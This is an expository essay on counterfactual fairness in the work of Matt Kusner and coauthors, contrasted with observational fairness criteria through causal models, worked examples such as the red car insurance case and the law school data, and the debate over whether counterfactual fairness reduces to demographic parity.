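# Counterfactual fairness and observational fairness criteria in the work of Matt Kusner and coauthors

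## The fairness criteria and how they differ

Researchers in algorithmic fairness have proposed many mathematical criteria for judging whether computer predictions treat people fairly. The predictions may be about who will repay a loan, do well at university or commit another crime after leaving jail. Most criteria compare groups and require, for example, that a lender's algorithm approve men and women at the same rate. Counterfactual fairness instead applies to individuals. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) called a prediction fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different demographic group.

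Matt Kusner is an associate professor at Polytechnique Montréal and a member of Mila, the Quebec artificial intelligence institute. He has held a Canada CIFAR AI Chair since 2025, according to his profile from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). He wrote the 2017 paper with Joshua Loftus, Chris Russell and Ricardo Silva, and shares equal credit for it with Loftus and Russell.

### Criteria that data alone can check

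Suppose a bank must decide who gets a loan. The protected attribute, A, is a characteristic on which the bank must not discriminate, such as race or sex, coded here as 0 or 1. X is the other information the bank records about an applicant, such as income and employment. Y is the outcome in the data, 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if they defaulted. Ŷ is the algorithm's prediction of Y, and the bank lends when Ŷ = 1. U is the set of background variables, which are unrecorded causes that no recorded variable influences, such as whether an employer who once interviewed the applicant was prejudiced.

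The simplest rule is fairness through unawareness, under which A is not an input:

Ŷ = f(X)

The bank's software isn't given the applicant's sex, but the other features, X, can carry the same information. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, reject the rule of leaving out the protected attribute because of "redundant encodings", their term for other features that can be used to predict it. An address, for example, often reveals race. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes a hiring algorithm that learns to favor math majors without being given anyone's sex, in a society that steers men into math and women away from it. The same entry recounts the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. COMPAS does not take race as an input, yet the news site ProPublica found in 2016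 that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants.

Demographic parity looks at the predictions instead of the inputs:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Demographic parity requires the bank to approve the same share of each group. Hardt and colleagues object to this for two reasons. First, a bank can satisfy it by lending to people likely to repay in one group and to people picked almost at random in the other, which may happen without malice if the bank has little data on the second group. Second, where repayment rates differ between the groups, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor, one with Ŷ = Y for everybody.

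Their own proposal brings in the outcome. Equality of opportunity is the condition

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

Among people who would repay, members of both groups have the same chance of a loan. Equalized odds extends the condition to the people who would default:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

A perfect predictor always satisfies both equality of opportunity and equalized odds. The 2017 paper discusses equality of opportunity. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, a review by the same four authors (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018), discusses equalized odds, so the two papers' arguments about an error-rate criterion do not always concern the same condition.

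Calibration, or predictive parity when predictions are yes or no, swaps the places of Y and Ŷ:

P(Y = 1 | A = 0, Ŷ = ŷ) = P(Y = 1 | A = 1, Ŷ = ŷ), for each prediction ŷ

The share of applicants approved by the bank who repay is the same in each group, so an approval predicts repayment equally well for all groups. The share of refused applicants who would repay is also the same in each group.

Invented figures for 100 applicants from each group show how far apart these conditions lie.

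| | Approved, would repay | Approved, would default | Refused, would repay | Refused, would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A = 0 | 45 | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Group A = 1 | 15 | 20 | 5 | 60 |

In both groups the bank approves 75% of those who would repay and 25% of those who would default, so equalized odds holds. Demographic parity fails, because the bank approves 55 applicants from one group and 35 from the other. Calibration fails as well: about 82% of approved applicants repay in the first group and about 43% in the second. (When the criteria can hold together is the subject of the impossibility results, to which a later section turns.)

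Demographic parity, equality of opportunity, equalized odds and calibration are observational criteria, meaning that they depend only on the joint distribution of the variables in the data. Anyone with a table of A, Y and Ŷ can check them. Hardt and colleagues call their criterion "oblivious" because it does not depend on X or on how the algorithm works. They consider this a strength, since outsiders often have access only to scores and outcomes.

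*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) proposed an older criterion, now known as individual fairness, which requires that similar people get similar predictions. It needs a metric, a function d(i, j) that measures how far apart applicants i and j are for the task at hand. The two applicants' chances of a loan may differ by no more than d(i, j). Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organization might set the metric, and they concede that finding one is among the hardest parts of their scheme. Loftus and colleagues object that the scheme replaces the problem of defining fairness with the problem of defining a fair distance. Because so many features vary with race or gender, a seemingly neutral distance may reintroduce discrimination.

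### Causal models and counterfactuals

Counterfactual fairness also concerns individuals, but in place of a metric it needs a structural causal model, a tool that Kusner and colleagues take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The model consists of the background variables U with a probability distribution, the observable variables V, and a set of functions F, one for each observable variable. Each function computes its variable from that variable's direct causes:

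Vᵢ = fᵢ(observable causes of Vᵢ, background causes of Vᵢ)

A causal graph has an arrow from every cause to its effect and must contain no loops. A variable is a descendant of A if following the arrows from A leads to it.

A footnote in the 2017 paper illustrates this with a model of hiring. In a simplified version, an applicant has a job (E = 1) if she is qualified (Q = 1) and either the employer is unprejudiced (P = 0) or she is not in the group that prejudiced employers reject (A = 0). Q and P are background variables, and E is a descendant of A. Suppose that half of all applicants are qualified, half of employers are prejudiced, and Q, P and A are independent of each other. Then a quarter of group 1 has a job, compared with half of group 0.

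An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. For example, setting A to 0 for everyone would raise group 1's employment rate to one half. Unlike this population-level result, a counterfactual is about one person, of whom something is already known. Suppose an applicant from group 1 has no job, and we want to know whether she would have had one if she had belonged to group 0. The calculation has three steps.

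1. **Abduction** uses the evidence to update beliefs about the background variables. Of the four equally likely combinations of Q and P, her unemployment excludes only "qualified, unprejudiced employer". Three remain, and she is qualified in one of them.
2. **Action** performs the intervention. The equation for A becomes A = 0.
3. **Prediction** runs the altered model with the updated beliefs. With A = 0 she has a job whenever she is qualified, so the answer is yes with probability 1/3.

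The figure is lower than the population's one half because her unemployment is some evidence that she is not qualified. It is above zero because prejudice may explain her unemployment instead.

### The definition of counterfactual fairness

With this machinery Kusner and colleagues state their criterion. A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every x and a,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

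for every prediction y and every value a′ that A can take. The conditions after the bar are the same on both sides: they are the facts about this person, including her actual group, and they drive the abduction step. The subscripts A←a and A←a′ stand for the two worlds, one with her actual group and one with another. U appears in both because she keeps the same background variables.

Suppose that the bank lends to everyone who has a job. The unemployed applicant from group 1 gets no loan in the actual world but would get one with probability 1/3 in the counterfactual world, so the rule is not counterfactually fair even though it does not use A.

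The criterion compares distributions because the evidence may not determine a person's background variables. The paper's supplement considers a stricter version, in which the two predictions must be equal with probability one, and notes that the two versions are equivalent for the predictors the paper's algorithm builds. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, recalls that the authors insisted on conditioning on A to make explicit that unawareness was "a silly concept" and that a predictor should use the information in A.

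The easiest way to build such a predictor is to make Ŷ a function only of variables that are not descendants of A, which guarantees counterfactual fairness by Lemma 1 of the 2017 paper. If no chain of arrows leads from A to a variable W, changing A does not change the distribution of W or of anything computed from W. Background variables qualify because no observable variable causes them. In the hiring example, the predictor could use Q, as far as Q can be inferred, but not E.

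The lemma's condition is sufficient but not necessary. A fair predictor may use descendants of A if their dependence on A cancels out overall, which Kusner and colleagues expect to be unusual. *Counterfactually Fair Representation* (2023) points out that most or all of the available features may be descendants of A, and that dropping them throws away important information. Kusner and colleagues met this problem in their own test case, predicting first-year grades at US law schools. They judged that race and sex had biased both the entrance exam scores and the college grades in the data, which left no recorded feature to use, so they had to estimate unobserved ones.

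### Why changing A in the input is a different test

The term "counterfactual fairness" is also often used for a simpler procedure, which changes A in the input, leaves everything else the same, and checks whether the output changes. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) restates the 2017 definition this way, with all other attributes held constant. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) defines the criterion using pairs of inputs that differ only in the sensitive attribute. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in language models that triage emergency patients, cites Kusner and colleagues for swapping demographic details "while preserving all clinical content".

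The 2017 definition holds constant only what A does not cause. Everything downstream of A takes the value the equations give it after A changes. *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (2018), by the same four authors, constructs the counterfactual world by setting A and then "propagating the change to all descendants". Some later accounts get this wrong, but *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) warns that altering the sensitive attribute is not enough to make a counterfactual sample. In the hiring example, swapping only the group of the unemployed woman from group 1 gives an unemployed woman from group 0, whereas in the counterfactual she may well have a job.

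So the swap detects whether an algorithm uses A directly. Every unaware algorithm passes because it has no A to change, so the swap is close to a test for unawareness, the rule that the 2017 paper set out to criticize. The swap does have a proper causal interpretation in some settings. Kusner and colleagues discuss experiments that randomize the names on job applications, and they interpret these as interventions on one aspect of race, how others perceive it. Similarly, if A means "the sex that the reader of this record perceives", nothing else in the record needs to change, because the name at the top does not cause the rest. Such an audit can find bias in the reader, but not bias that entered earlier, when somebody examined the patient and wrote the record.

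### The red car

The 2017 paper's main illustration shows that the two tests can even give opposite verdicts. An insurer wants to predict accident risk, Y. Aggressive driving, U, is unobserved; it raises the risk of accidents and also makes people prefer red cars. Members of one racial group, A = 1, like red cars more for reasons unrelated to how they drive, and they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. Let X measure a driver's preference for red cars, and let

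X = 2A + U and Y = 3U

where A is 0 or 1 with even odds, and U is independent of A with mean 0 and variance 1. (Scores of zero therefore mean average risk.)

An insurer who follows fairness through unawareness regresses Y on X alone. The slope of the best-fitting line is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. The covariance is 3. The variance is 4 × ¼ + 1 = 2, because A has variance ¼. The slope is thus 1.5, and since X averages 1 and Y averages 0, the prediction is

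Ŷ = 1.5(X − 1)

Two equally aggressive drivers with U = 1 both have a true risk of 3, but the driver from group 0 has X = 1 and a score of 0, while the driver from group 1 has X = 3 and a score of 3. The same 3-point gap appears at every level of aggression, and the average score is 1.5 for group 1 and −1.5 for group 0, although the two groups are equally safe.

If the insurer includes A in the regression, the result is

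Ŷ = 3X − 6A

which scores both drivers 3. The term −6A removes exactly the part of X that comes from group membership, and what remains is 3U. This is the cancellation that Lemma 1 leaves room for: X is a descendant of A, but the prediction as a whole does not depend on A once U is fixed.

For the driver from group 1, abduction gives U = 3 − 2 = 1, and setting A to 0 changes X from 3 to 1. The unaware score drops from 3 to 0, so that predictor is unfair. The score of the fair predictor, which uses A, stays at 3. The naive swap changes A but leaves X at 3, so the unaware score stays the same and the fair predictor's score rises from 3 to 9. An auditor who relied on the swap would therefore misjudge both predictors.

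The example contradicts the intuition behind unawareness. Race had no effect on accidents, yet leaving it out of the regression created a racial penalty, and the insurer needed to know each driver's race to remove it. Kusner and colleagues prove the general result for linear models of this form, and note that no predictor that depends on X alone can be counterfactually fair here unless it gives everyone the same score. Dwork and colleagues had described a similar failure without a causal model. If the most talented students of one culture go into engineering and those of another go into finance, a recruiter who ignores culture and selects only by field of study will pick the wrong people from one of the cultures.

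Adding A to the regression worked because A had no effect on Y, but it does not always work. Kusner and colleagues also consider a university that predicts success after graduation, where discrimination affects the outcome itself. If the equation for Y becomes Y = 3U + A, regression on X and A returns 3X − 5A. This equals 3U + A, so it reproduces the discrimination, and its predictions differ by one point between two people with the same U but different A. A fair predictor here must depend on U alone, and the best one is 3U + 0.5. The university cannot observe U, so it computes this as 3X − 6A + 0.5, using A only to work out U. In the law school simulations, too, the predictor with race and sex among its inputs was further from counterfactual fairness than the unaware one.

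One practical objection to using A is that doing so may be illegal. Loftus and colleagues note, in discussing demographic parity, that the law sometimes prohibits treating otherwise similar people differently because of a protected attribute. Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that US antidiscrimination law is less of a barrier than many algorithm designers assume, and that their caution makes their algorithms less accurate and fair than they could be.

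## Why the authors say fairness requires causal assumptions

Kusner, Loftus, Russell and Silva argue that nobody can judge whether a prediction is fair, by their own criterion or any other, without assuming something about causes. They reason that whether a disparity is unfair depends on how it arose, and that different causal histories can produce the same data. A criterion that depends only on the data therefore cannot settle whether a prediction is fair. Since any verdict rests on causal assumptions, they conclude that people should state those assumptions where others can criticize them.

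### Berkeley and the choice of department

In the fall of 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted about 44.3% of the men who applied for graduate study and 34.6% of the women, violating demographic parity by almost ten percentage points. Yet each department admitted men and women at about the same rate, and the gap arose because a larger share of the women applied to the most selective departments. Loftus and colleagues point out that comparing applicants within departments makes sense only because we believe that the choice of department affects the chance of admission. A statistician who adjusts for department is therefore making a causal assumption, even without drawing a causal graph.

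In the supplement to their 2017 paper, Kusner and colleagues judge the gap between men's and women's admission rates at Berkeley acceptable if applicants control their choice of department, and add that sex would then not need to count as a protected attribute. In their 2018 review, the same four authors are more doubtful. They quote the original Berkeley researchers, who thought that women were "shunted by their socialisation and education" into crowded and poorly funded fields, and they note that applicants did not choose the gender norms they grew up with.

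A causal model shows that this disagreement is about the arrow from sex to department, but does not resolve it. Kusner and coauthors also define a path-specific version of counterfactual fairness for people who consider some arrows acceptable. If sex influenced admission both directly and through department, a predictor could use the applicant's department without adjustment but would have to remove the direct influence.

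The claim that origins matter is a moral one. Loftus and colleagues support it with egalitarian philosophy and with experiments in which most participants based how much redistribution they favored on how much control people had over their outcomes. Someone who believes that a university owes men and women equal admission rates, whatever the reason for the gap, can reject this claim and does not need the rest of the argument.

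### Different histories, same data

*The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, a 2020 comment in *Nature* by Loftus and Kusner, describes an algorithm used across the United States that underestimated the health needs of Black patients because it used health-care costs as a proxy for need. Black patients had lower costs because systemic racism impeded their access to treatment, but it is impossible to tell from low costs alone whether a patient is healthy or cannot get care.

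Police stops are a harder case, because the way police collect the data can create a disparity that does not exist in the population. Suppose police records show more drug possession among the people stopped from group 1 than among those stopped from group 0. Loftus and colleagues describe two causal structures that fit such records. In one, race affects drug possession but not who gets stopped. In the other, race affects only who gets stopped, while a factor the police do not record affects both stops and possession.

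In an invented example, half of each group goes out late at night. Of these people, 30% carry drugs, compared with 10% of everyone else, so 20% of each group carries drugs. Officers stop 10% of each group, but they choose members of group 0 at random and members of group 1 only from those out at night.

| | If race affects possession | If race affects only who gets stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0, whole population | 20% | 20% |
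| Group 1, whole population | 30% | 20% |
| Group 0, people stopped | 20% | 20% |
| Group 1, people stopped | 30% | 30% |

The police see only the last two rows, which are identical in both columns. They may cite the 30% to justify more stops of group 1, and those stops will produce more records of the same kind.

Since the data are the same, an observational criterion must give the same result for both columns. If one situation is fair and the other is not, that result is wrong for one of them. In *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (2019), Kilbertus, Ball, Kusner, Silva and colleagues credit this point to Hardt and colleagues, who invented equalized odds. The limit applies only to the data at hand. Loftus and colleagues accept that a controlled experiment could tell the two structures apart, and here the police could search people at random.

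### Why average effects are not enough

One might hope to stop at causal claims of the kind that experiments can test. A criterion of this sort would require that setting A to 0 for everyone and setting it to 1 for everyone lead to the same share of favorable predictions:

P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = 0)) = P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = 1))

where "do" marks an intervention. The authors reject this as a test of fairness because it constrains only an average. In an example from the 2018 review, U is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the rule gives a favorable decision exactly when A and U match.

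| | U = 0 | U = 1 | Share favorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | favorable | unfavorable | 50% |
| A = 1 | unfavorable | favorable | 50% |

The average effect of the protected attribute A can be zero even when changing A would reverse the decision for every person, because the individual effects cancel out. Kusner and colleagues add that to deny that such cancellation happens in practice is implicitly to make a counterfactual claim.

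The example also exposes a weakness in their own position. The table could describe an outcome in the world, such as who repays a loan. In an alternative world, people repay whenever U = 1 and A has no influence. In both worlds, half of each group repays, and half would still repay if an experimenter could assign A at random. Nobody can be observed with both values of A at once, so no experiment on A can show which equation is true unless someone can also measure U.

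Kusner and colleagues concede that structural equations are in general unfalsifiable even with experimental data on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same distribution. They call such models "provisional", meaning conjectures to revise if, for example, somebody later measures a previously hidden variable. The case for stating assumptions openly therefore rests partly on the fact that they cannot be checked against data.

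### Three levels of assumption and the law school test

How much a modeler must assume depends on how much information the predictor is to use. Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels.

- **Level 1** uses only recorded features that are not descendants of A. The modeler needs to know which features A influences and nothing more, but there may be few or no features left.
- **Level 2** adds unobserved causes, chosen from knowledge of the field, and estimates their probable values from each person's record.
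- **Level 3** makes the model fully deterministic. Each feature might equal a function of its causes plus an error term, which the modeler can then calculate exactly and use as an input.

Their test used a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. The task was to predict first-year grades from college grades, entrance exam scores, race and sex. They could not use Level 1 because they believed race and sex had biased every other recorded feature.

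For Level 2, they assumed that a student's unobserved "knowledge" is independent of race and sex and affects college grades, exam scores and first-year grades. For Level 3, they predicted college grades and exam scores from race and sex alone and kept the residuals, the amounts by which each student did better or worse than predicted. They trained all the predictors on 80% of the students and measured the error on the rest.

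| Predictor | Inputs | Test error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | all features, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | college grades and exam scores | 0.894 |
| Level 2 | estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
| Level 3 | residuals | 0.918 |

The two counterfactually fair predictors had errors about 4% and 3% higher than the unaware one. These errors are relative to recorded first-year grades, which the authors also consider biased, so they would expect a fair predictor to lose some accuracy.

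To test fairness, Kusner and coauthors assumed that the Level 2 model was the true model of the world and fitted it to the data. They then simulated students with their actual race and sex, and again with race or sex changed. Predictions from the full and unaware models shifted when race changed. They hardly moved when sex changed, because the fitted model had only a very weak link from sex to grades and scores.

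This procedure cannot show that the Level 2 predictor is fair to real law students. The model assumes that knowledge is independent of race and sex, so a predictor built on knowledge will pass the test. The authors anticipate this objection and call it unwarranted because researchers usually assess causal methods on simulations that satisfy the methods' assumptions. That is a reasonable defense of the algorithm, but it leaves open whether the assumed model describes American law schools.

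### If the model is wrong

The same four authors took up this problem in a companion paper, *When Worlds Collide* (Russell, Kusner and colleagues, 2017). They note that experts may disagree about whether an arrow in a model exists, how to separate signal from noise in an unobserved variable, or which paths from A count as unfair. Requiring exact fairness under every candidate model does not help, because each model adds constraints until only a predictor that gives everyone the same score satisfies them all.

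Kusner and his coauthors therefore relax the criterion. A predictor is approximately fair if changing the protected attribute A shifts a person's prediction by no more than ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The training procedure minimizes prediction error plus a penalty for violations under each candidate causal model, and the modeler increases the penalty's weight until the condition holds.

On the law school data, Kusner and coauthors required approximate fairness under both the Level 2 and the Level 3 model. As they tightened ε, the method reliably became fairer and less accurate. They then predicted reoffending with the COMPAS data, using two models that differed in whether certain arrows were present. Even under strict settings, their classifiers were clearly more accurate than a constant prediction, and as ε grew they began to approach the accuracy of an unconstrained classifier.

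A NeurIPS reviewer objected that the method still needs a finite list of known candidate models, and asked where that list would come from. The method protects only against mistakes that at least one model on the list avoids.

Kilbertus and colleagues address an error that a list of candidate causal models may miss, a hidden common cause of two variables. In the law school case, an unrecorded factor might raise both college grades and exam scores, making their error terms correlated. Their procedure builds a predictor that is fair if there is no such correlation, then searches for the correlations, up to a chosen limit, that make it most unfair. An analyst can also find the smallest correlation that would cause unacceptable unfairness and ask experts whether it is plausible. In their experiments, even under strong hidden confounding, counterfactually fair predictors lost less fairness than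 predictors that used all features or all features except the protected attribute A.

The sharpest criticism of the law school model uses Kusner and coauthors' own point about selection against them. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) observe in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* that nearly all the models they found in this literature assume that nothing in the model causes the protected attribute A and that the background variables are independent. Together these assumptions imply that if the men in the sample had been born female, their grades and scores would have the same distribution as those of the women actually in it, as one would expect in a randomized trial.

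The law school data, however, contain only people who reached law school. Fawkes and colleagues note that most men who went to college in the 1950s would probably not have gone had they been born female. They also imagine an applicant whose disability halves the hours she can study. She must be exceptional to have applied at all, and without the disability she would have outperformed most applicants. The standard model instead gives her the counterfactual record of an average applicant without a disability, so a predictor that is fair according to the model fails to correct for the disadvantage she overcame.

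Fawkes and colleagues prove that a model of this class can recover the true counterfactuals only if selection into the sample satisfies a special balancing condition. The remedies above do not solve this problem. Both law school models in *When Worlds Collide* make the assumption in question, and the sensitivity analysis for that example varies the correlation between two error terms but does not account for how selection can make those terms depend on race.

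### Can race be changed in a model?

Some critics doubt that the counterfactual question has an answer. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) argue in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* that one must say what race is before asking what would have happened to a Latina applicant had she been white. If races do not exist, as skeptics hold, there is nothing to change. If race consists of historical and political relations, as social constructivists hold, one cannot change it for one person while leaving the rest of her the same. Treating race as a physical attribute of the individual fits the calculation best, but Kasirzadeh and Smart reject this view as scientifically outdated and liable to reinforce the associations that fairness research is meant to remove.

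Kusner and colleagues addressed an earlier form of this doubt in 2017. They consider it "counterproductive" to deny that race and sex can be causes. In their view, an intervention on race is shorthand for a combination of more specific interventions, each of which may be possible alone although nobody could carry them all out together. One such intervention is changing the name on a job application, and with it the race that an employer perceives. We find the causal chains from race to outcomes plausible, they argue, and this is why we can say the unfairness is real.

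Kasirzadeh and Smart object that appealing to perceived race is merely convenient for causal modeling, since people do not agree on what they perceive race to be. The 2017 reply is convincing for the name experiments, where the intervention is precise, but weaker for the law school model, whose single variable for race has to represent everything that affected a student's education before she applied. The two sides are closer on the remedy than their dispute suggests. Kasirzadeh and Smart would still allow counterfactuals, but they want modelers to state what they take race to be and why. This adds one more assumption to those Kusner and colleagues already want modelers to state.

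### Methods that need no causal model from the user

If fairness requires causal assumptions, a method that works without them should fall short somewhere. Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, propose to take any classifier f that has A among its inputs, run it once with each value of A, and average the two results:

f̂(x) = ½ [f(x, 0) + f(x, 1)]

They call their use of the word "counterfactual" purely operational, because the other features do not change. They prove that the averaged prediction is independent of A if the features X are independent of A. But under that condition every function of X is independent of A, including an ordinary unaware model's prediction, so the theorem shows no advantage over unawareness.

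The averaged prediction can still differ from that of a model trained without A. Suppose that lenders discriminate by race and that an applicant's address reveals race but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. A model trained without race will use the address as a substitute, while a model trained with race can use race directly, and averaging its predictions over race then removes the direct effect of race. In *FairPFN*, Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) used the same averaging as a baseline and found that it removed more of the causal effect of A than dropping A from the data did.

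The red car example shows the opposite. The regression that included race gave Ŷ = 3X − 6A, which was counterfactually fair. Averaging over A turns it into 3X − 3. Two drivers from different groups with the same aggression, U = 1, now score 0 and 6, whereas their scores differed by only 3 points under the unaware regression. Whether averaging helps or harms therefore depends on how A is related to X and Y, which is a causal question.

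In Arévalo and Oliva's own experiments, the method reduced accuracy only slightly, but its effect on group disparities varied. On data about adult incomes, the gap between men's and women's rates of positive predictions fell from 18.7 to 11.6 percentage points for logistic regression, but only from 19.3 to 18.4 for a random forest. They did not compare the method with a classifier trained without A, so the results do not show how much averaging adds beyond leaving A out.

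FairPFN is a more ambitious attempt, in which Robertson and colleagues trained a neural network on data from about 1.5 million synthetic causal models. For each model, they generated a biased dataset and the outcomes that would result without the influence of A, and the network learned to predict those outcomes from the biased data. To apply it to a new dataset, the user only has to specify which column is A. On the law school data, its predictions tracked the Level 3 residuals about as closely as those of a predictor built on the residuals, although FairPFN was not given them.

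FairPFN's users don't have to supply a causal model, because it was trained on data generated from many causal models. In all of them, A is a yes-or-no attribute that nothing else in the model causes. Robertson and colleagues report that FairPFN behaves like an ordinary classifier when this assumption fails. It also cannot distinguish the two histories of the police stops, since identical records lead to identical predictions. FairPFN still depends on causal assumptions, but they are specified in the program that generated the training data rather than in a graph drawn for one problem. Robertson and colleagues have published that program's code.

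## Whether counterfactual fairness is only demographic parity

Loftus and colleagues object that demographic parity often requires treating very similar people differently because their protected attributes differ. But the fair insurance formula in the red car example, Ŷ = 3X − 6A, does this too. If two drivers like red cars equally, with X = 3, the one in group 0 scores 9 and the one in group 1 scores 3. The formula's defenders can answer that these drivers are not really similar, because the causal model implies an aggression of 3 for the first and 1 for the second. Still, the formula satisfies demographic parity, since aggression has the same distribution in both groups. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that this is not a coincidence and that the two criteria are nearly the same. Silva wrote his 2024 note to refute this claim.

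### The link in the 2017 paper

Kusner and colleagues had themselves linked the two criteria. Lemma 2 in their supplement gives two conditions under which a predictor satisfies demographic parity, assuming that the background variables U are independent of A. First, A and X must determine every background variable that the predictor uses. Second, any recorded features it uses must be independent of A among people with the same values of those background variables. The red car formula meets both conditions because it depends only on U, which the insurer can compute as X − 2A, given that X = 2A + U. Kusner and colleagues conclude in the supplement that counterfactual fairness is a "counterfactual analog of demographic parity".

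The first condition often fails because a person's record gives only partial information about U. The 2017 algorithm then averages its predictions over the values of U that fit the record. If U is independent of A, the groups still have the same mean prediction, but the spread of predictions may differ between groups.

Suppose ability U has a standard normal distribution in both groups. An exam measures ability exactly in group 0, so X = U, but in group 1 it adds random noise with variance 1. The best estimate of ability is X for group 0 and X/2 for group 1. Both sets of estimates average zero, but their variance is 1 in group 0 and ½ in group 1, because estimates based on noisy scores stay closer to the mean. A university that admits everyone with an estimate above 1 takes about 16% of group 0 and 8% of group 1.

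### Rosenblatt and Witter's two theorems

Rosenblatt and Witter also assume that U is independent of A. The 2017 definition requires only that no recorded variable causes a background variable, but they point out that in every causal model they know of, nothing causes A either. They add that a model in which U depended on race or sex would be morally troubling, because U is supposed to represent what lies within a person's control.

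Their Theorem 5 states that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity. The proof averages the condition for counterfactual fairness over everyone in group 0. One side becomes the distribution of predictions that group 0 actually receives, and the other becomes the distribution the same people would receive if they belonged to group 1. Since U has the same distribution in both groups, this second distribution is also the one group 1 actually receives, so the two groups' distributions of predictions match. Fawkes and colleagues independently proved the same implication several months earlier.

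The exam example is consistent with the theorem because the theorem concerns predictions computed from U itself, while the university averages over plausible values of U. If it instead drew one plausible value at random for each applicant, that value would exceed 1 for about 16% of each group. The averaged estimate is not strictly counterfactually fair if the exam's noise counts as part of the model. An applicant from group 1 with X = 2 has an estimate of exactly 1, but had she been in group 0, her estimate would have equaled her true ability, which may be higher or lower.

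Theorem 4 goes from demographic parity to counterfactual fairness. Given any predictor that satisfies demographic parity, we can define a new background variable u as its prediction and let a new predictor output u. Parity ensures that u is independent of A, and changing A does not change the output, because the output depends only on u. The new predictor is therefore counterfactually fair in this new model, and it gives everyone the same prediction as the original.

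Theorem 4 guarantees very little. Hardt and colleagues describe a bank that satisfies parity by picking borrowers almost at random in one group. Under the theorem, one can treat each applicant's approval as a background variable and declare even this bank's policy counterfactually fair. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge this freedom. They cite a proof by Nilforoshan and coauthors that a predictor satisfying parity need not be counterfactually fair under a given causal model, and they reply that no one has supplied a model in their setting, so they may build one of their choice.

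*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) omits that qualification. It cites the theorems as showing that the two criteria are equivalent, and counts this against counterfactual fairness. It also objects that counterfactual fairness requires a causal graph. Demographic parity doesn't require one, so this objection is hard to reconcile with the claim that the criteria are equivalent.

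### Why parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness

Silva objects that Theorem 4 treats a mathematical construct as a real cause, a mistake he calls "reification". Counterfactual fairness is about what would have happened to a person under a causal model that somebody has reason to believe, so one cannot choose the model to suit the predictor.

In a simplified version of his counterexample, each applicant has two potential exam scores, X₀ if she belongs to group 0 and X₁ if she belongs to group 1. Both are standard normal and independent of A, and their correlation is ρ. The university sees only the score for her actual group and uses it as the prediction, so Ŷ = X. Demographic parity holds for every ρ, because scores have the same distribution in both groups.

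An applicant from group 0 who scored 1 has the counterfactual prediction X₁, which, given X₀ = 1, is normal with mean ρ and variance 1 − ρ². Counterfactual fairness requires X₁ to equal 1 with certainty, which happens only if ρ = 1. If the university admits everyone with a score above zero, it admits her, but her chance of admission in the other group would depend on ρ.

| Correlation ρ | Mean of counterfactual score | Standard deviation | Chance of admission in the other group |
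|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 72% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0% |

No data, even from an experiment, can determine ρ, because nobody takes the exam as a member of both groups. Theorem 4 in effect sets ρ to 1 by defining u as the applicant's score and keeping it fixed across the actual and counterfactual worlds.

Silva grants that parity can lead to counterfactual fairness under strong enough causal assumptions, as in the red car example. Any linear formula in X and A that satisfies parity there must be a multiple of U = X − 2A, plus a constant, so an insurer who cared only about parity would have ended up with a counterfactually fair formula. But this works because the equation X = 2A + U assumes that a driver has the same U in both worlds and that U affects X equally in both. Silva's counterexample refutes Theorem 4 as a claim about any causal model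 fixed in advance, but not the weaker claim that some suitable model can always be found.

### Where the other theorem stops

Silva accepts Theorem 5 in the simplest case, where no hidden common cause links A to the other variables and every effect of A counts as unfair. He argues that in other cases a counterfactually fair predictor may violate demographic parity.

One exception involves features that are associated with A but not caused by it. Suppose that 60% of group 0 and 30% of group 1 were born in prosperous neighborhoods. A child's race does not cause the parents' address, although the parents' own race may have influenced it. By Lemma 1, a predictor that favors people born in those neighborhoods is counterfactually fair with respect to the child's race, yet it favors 60% of one group and 30% of the other. Kusner and colleagues wrote that one should typically also protect the causes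 of a protected attribute, such as the mother's race. If the modeler protects the parents' race, the neighborhood becomes a descendant of a protected attribute and the exception no longer applies. Silva replies that counterfactual fairness never required this step and leaves the choice of protected attributes to human judgment. He is right about the definition, but many people would consider the neighborhood predictor unfair, so the example is a weak reason to prefer counterfactual fairness to parity.

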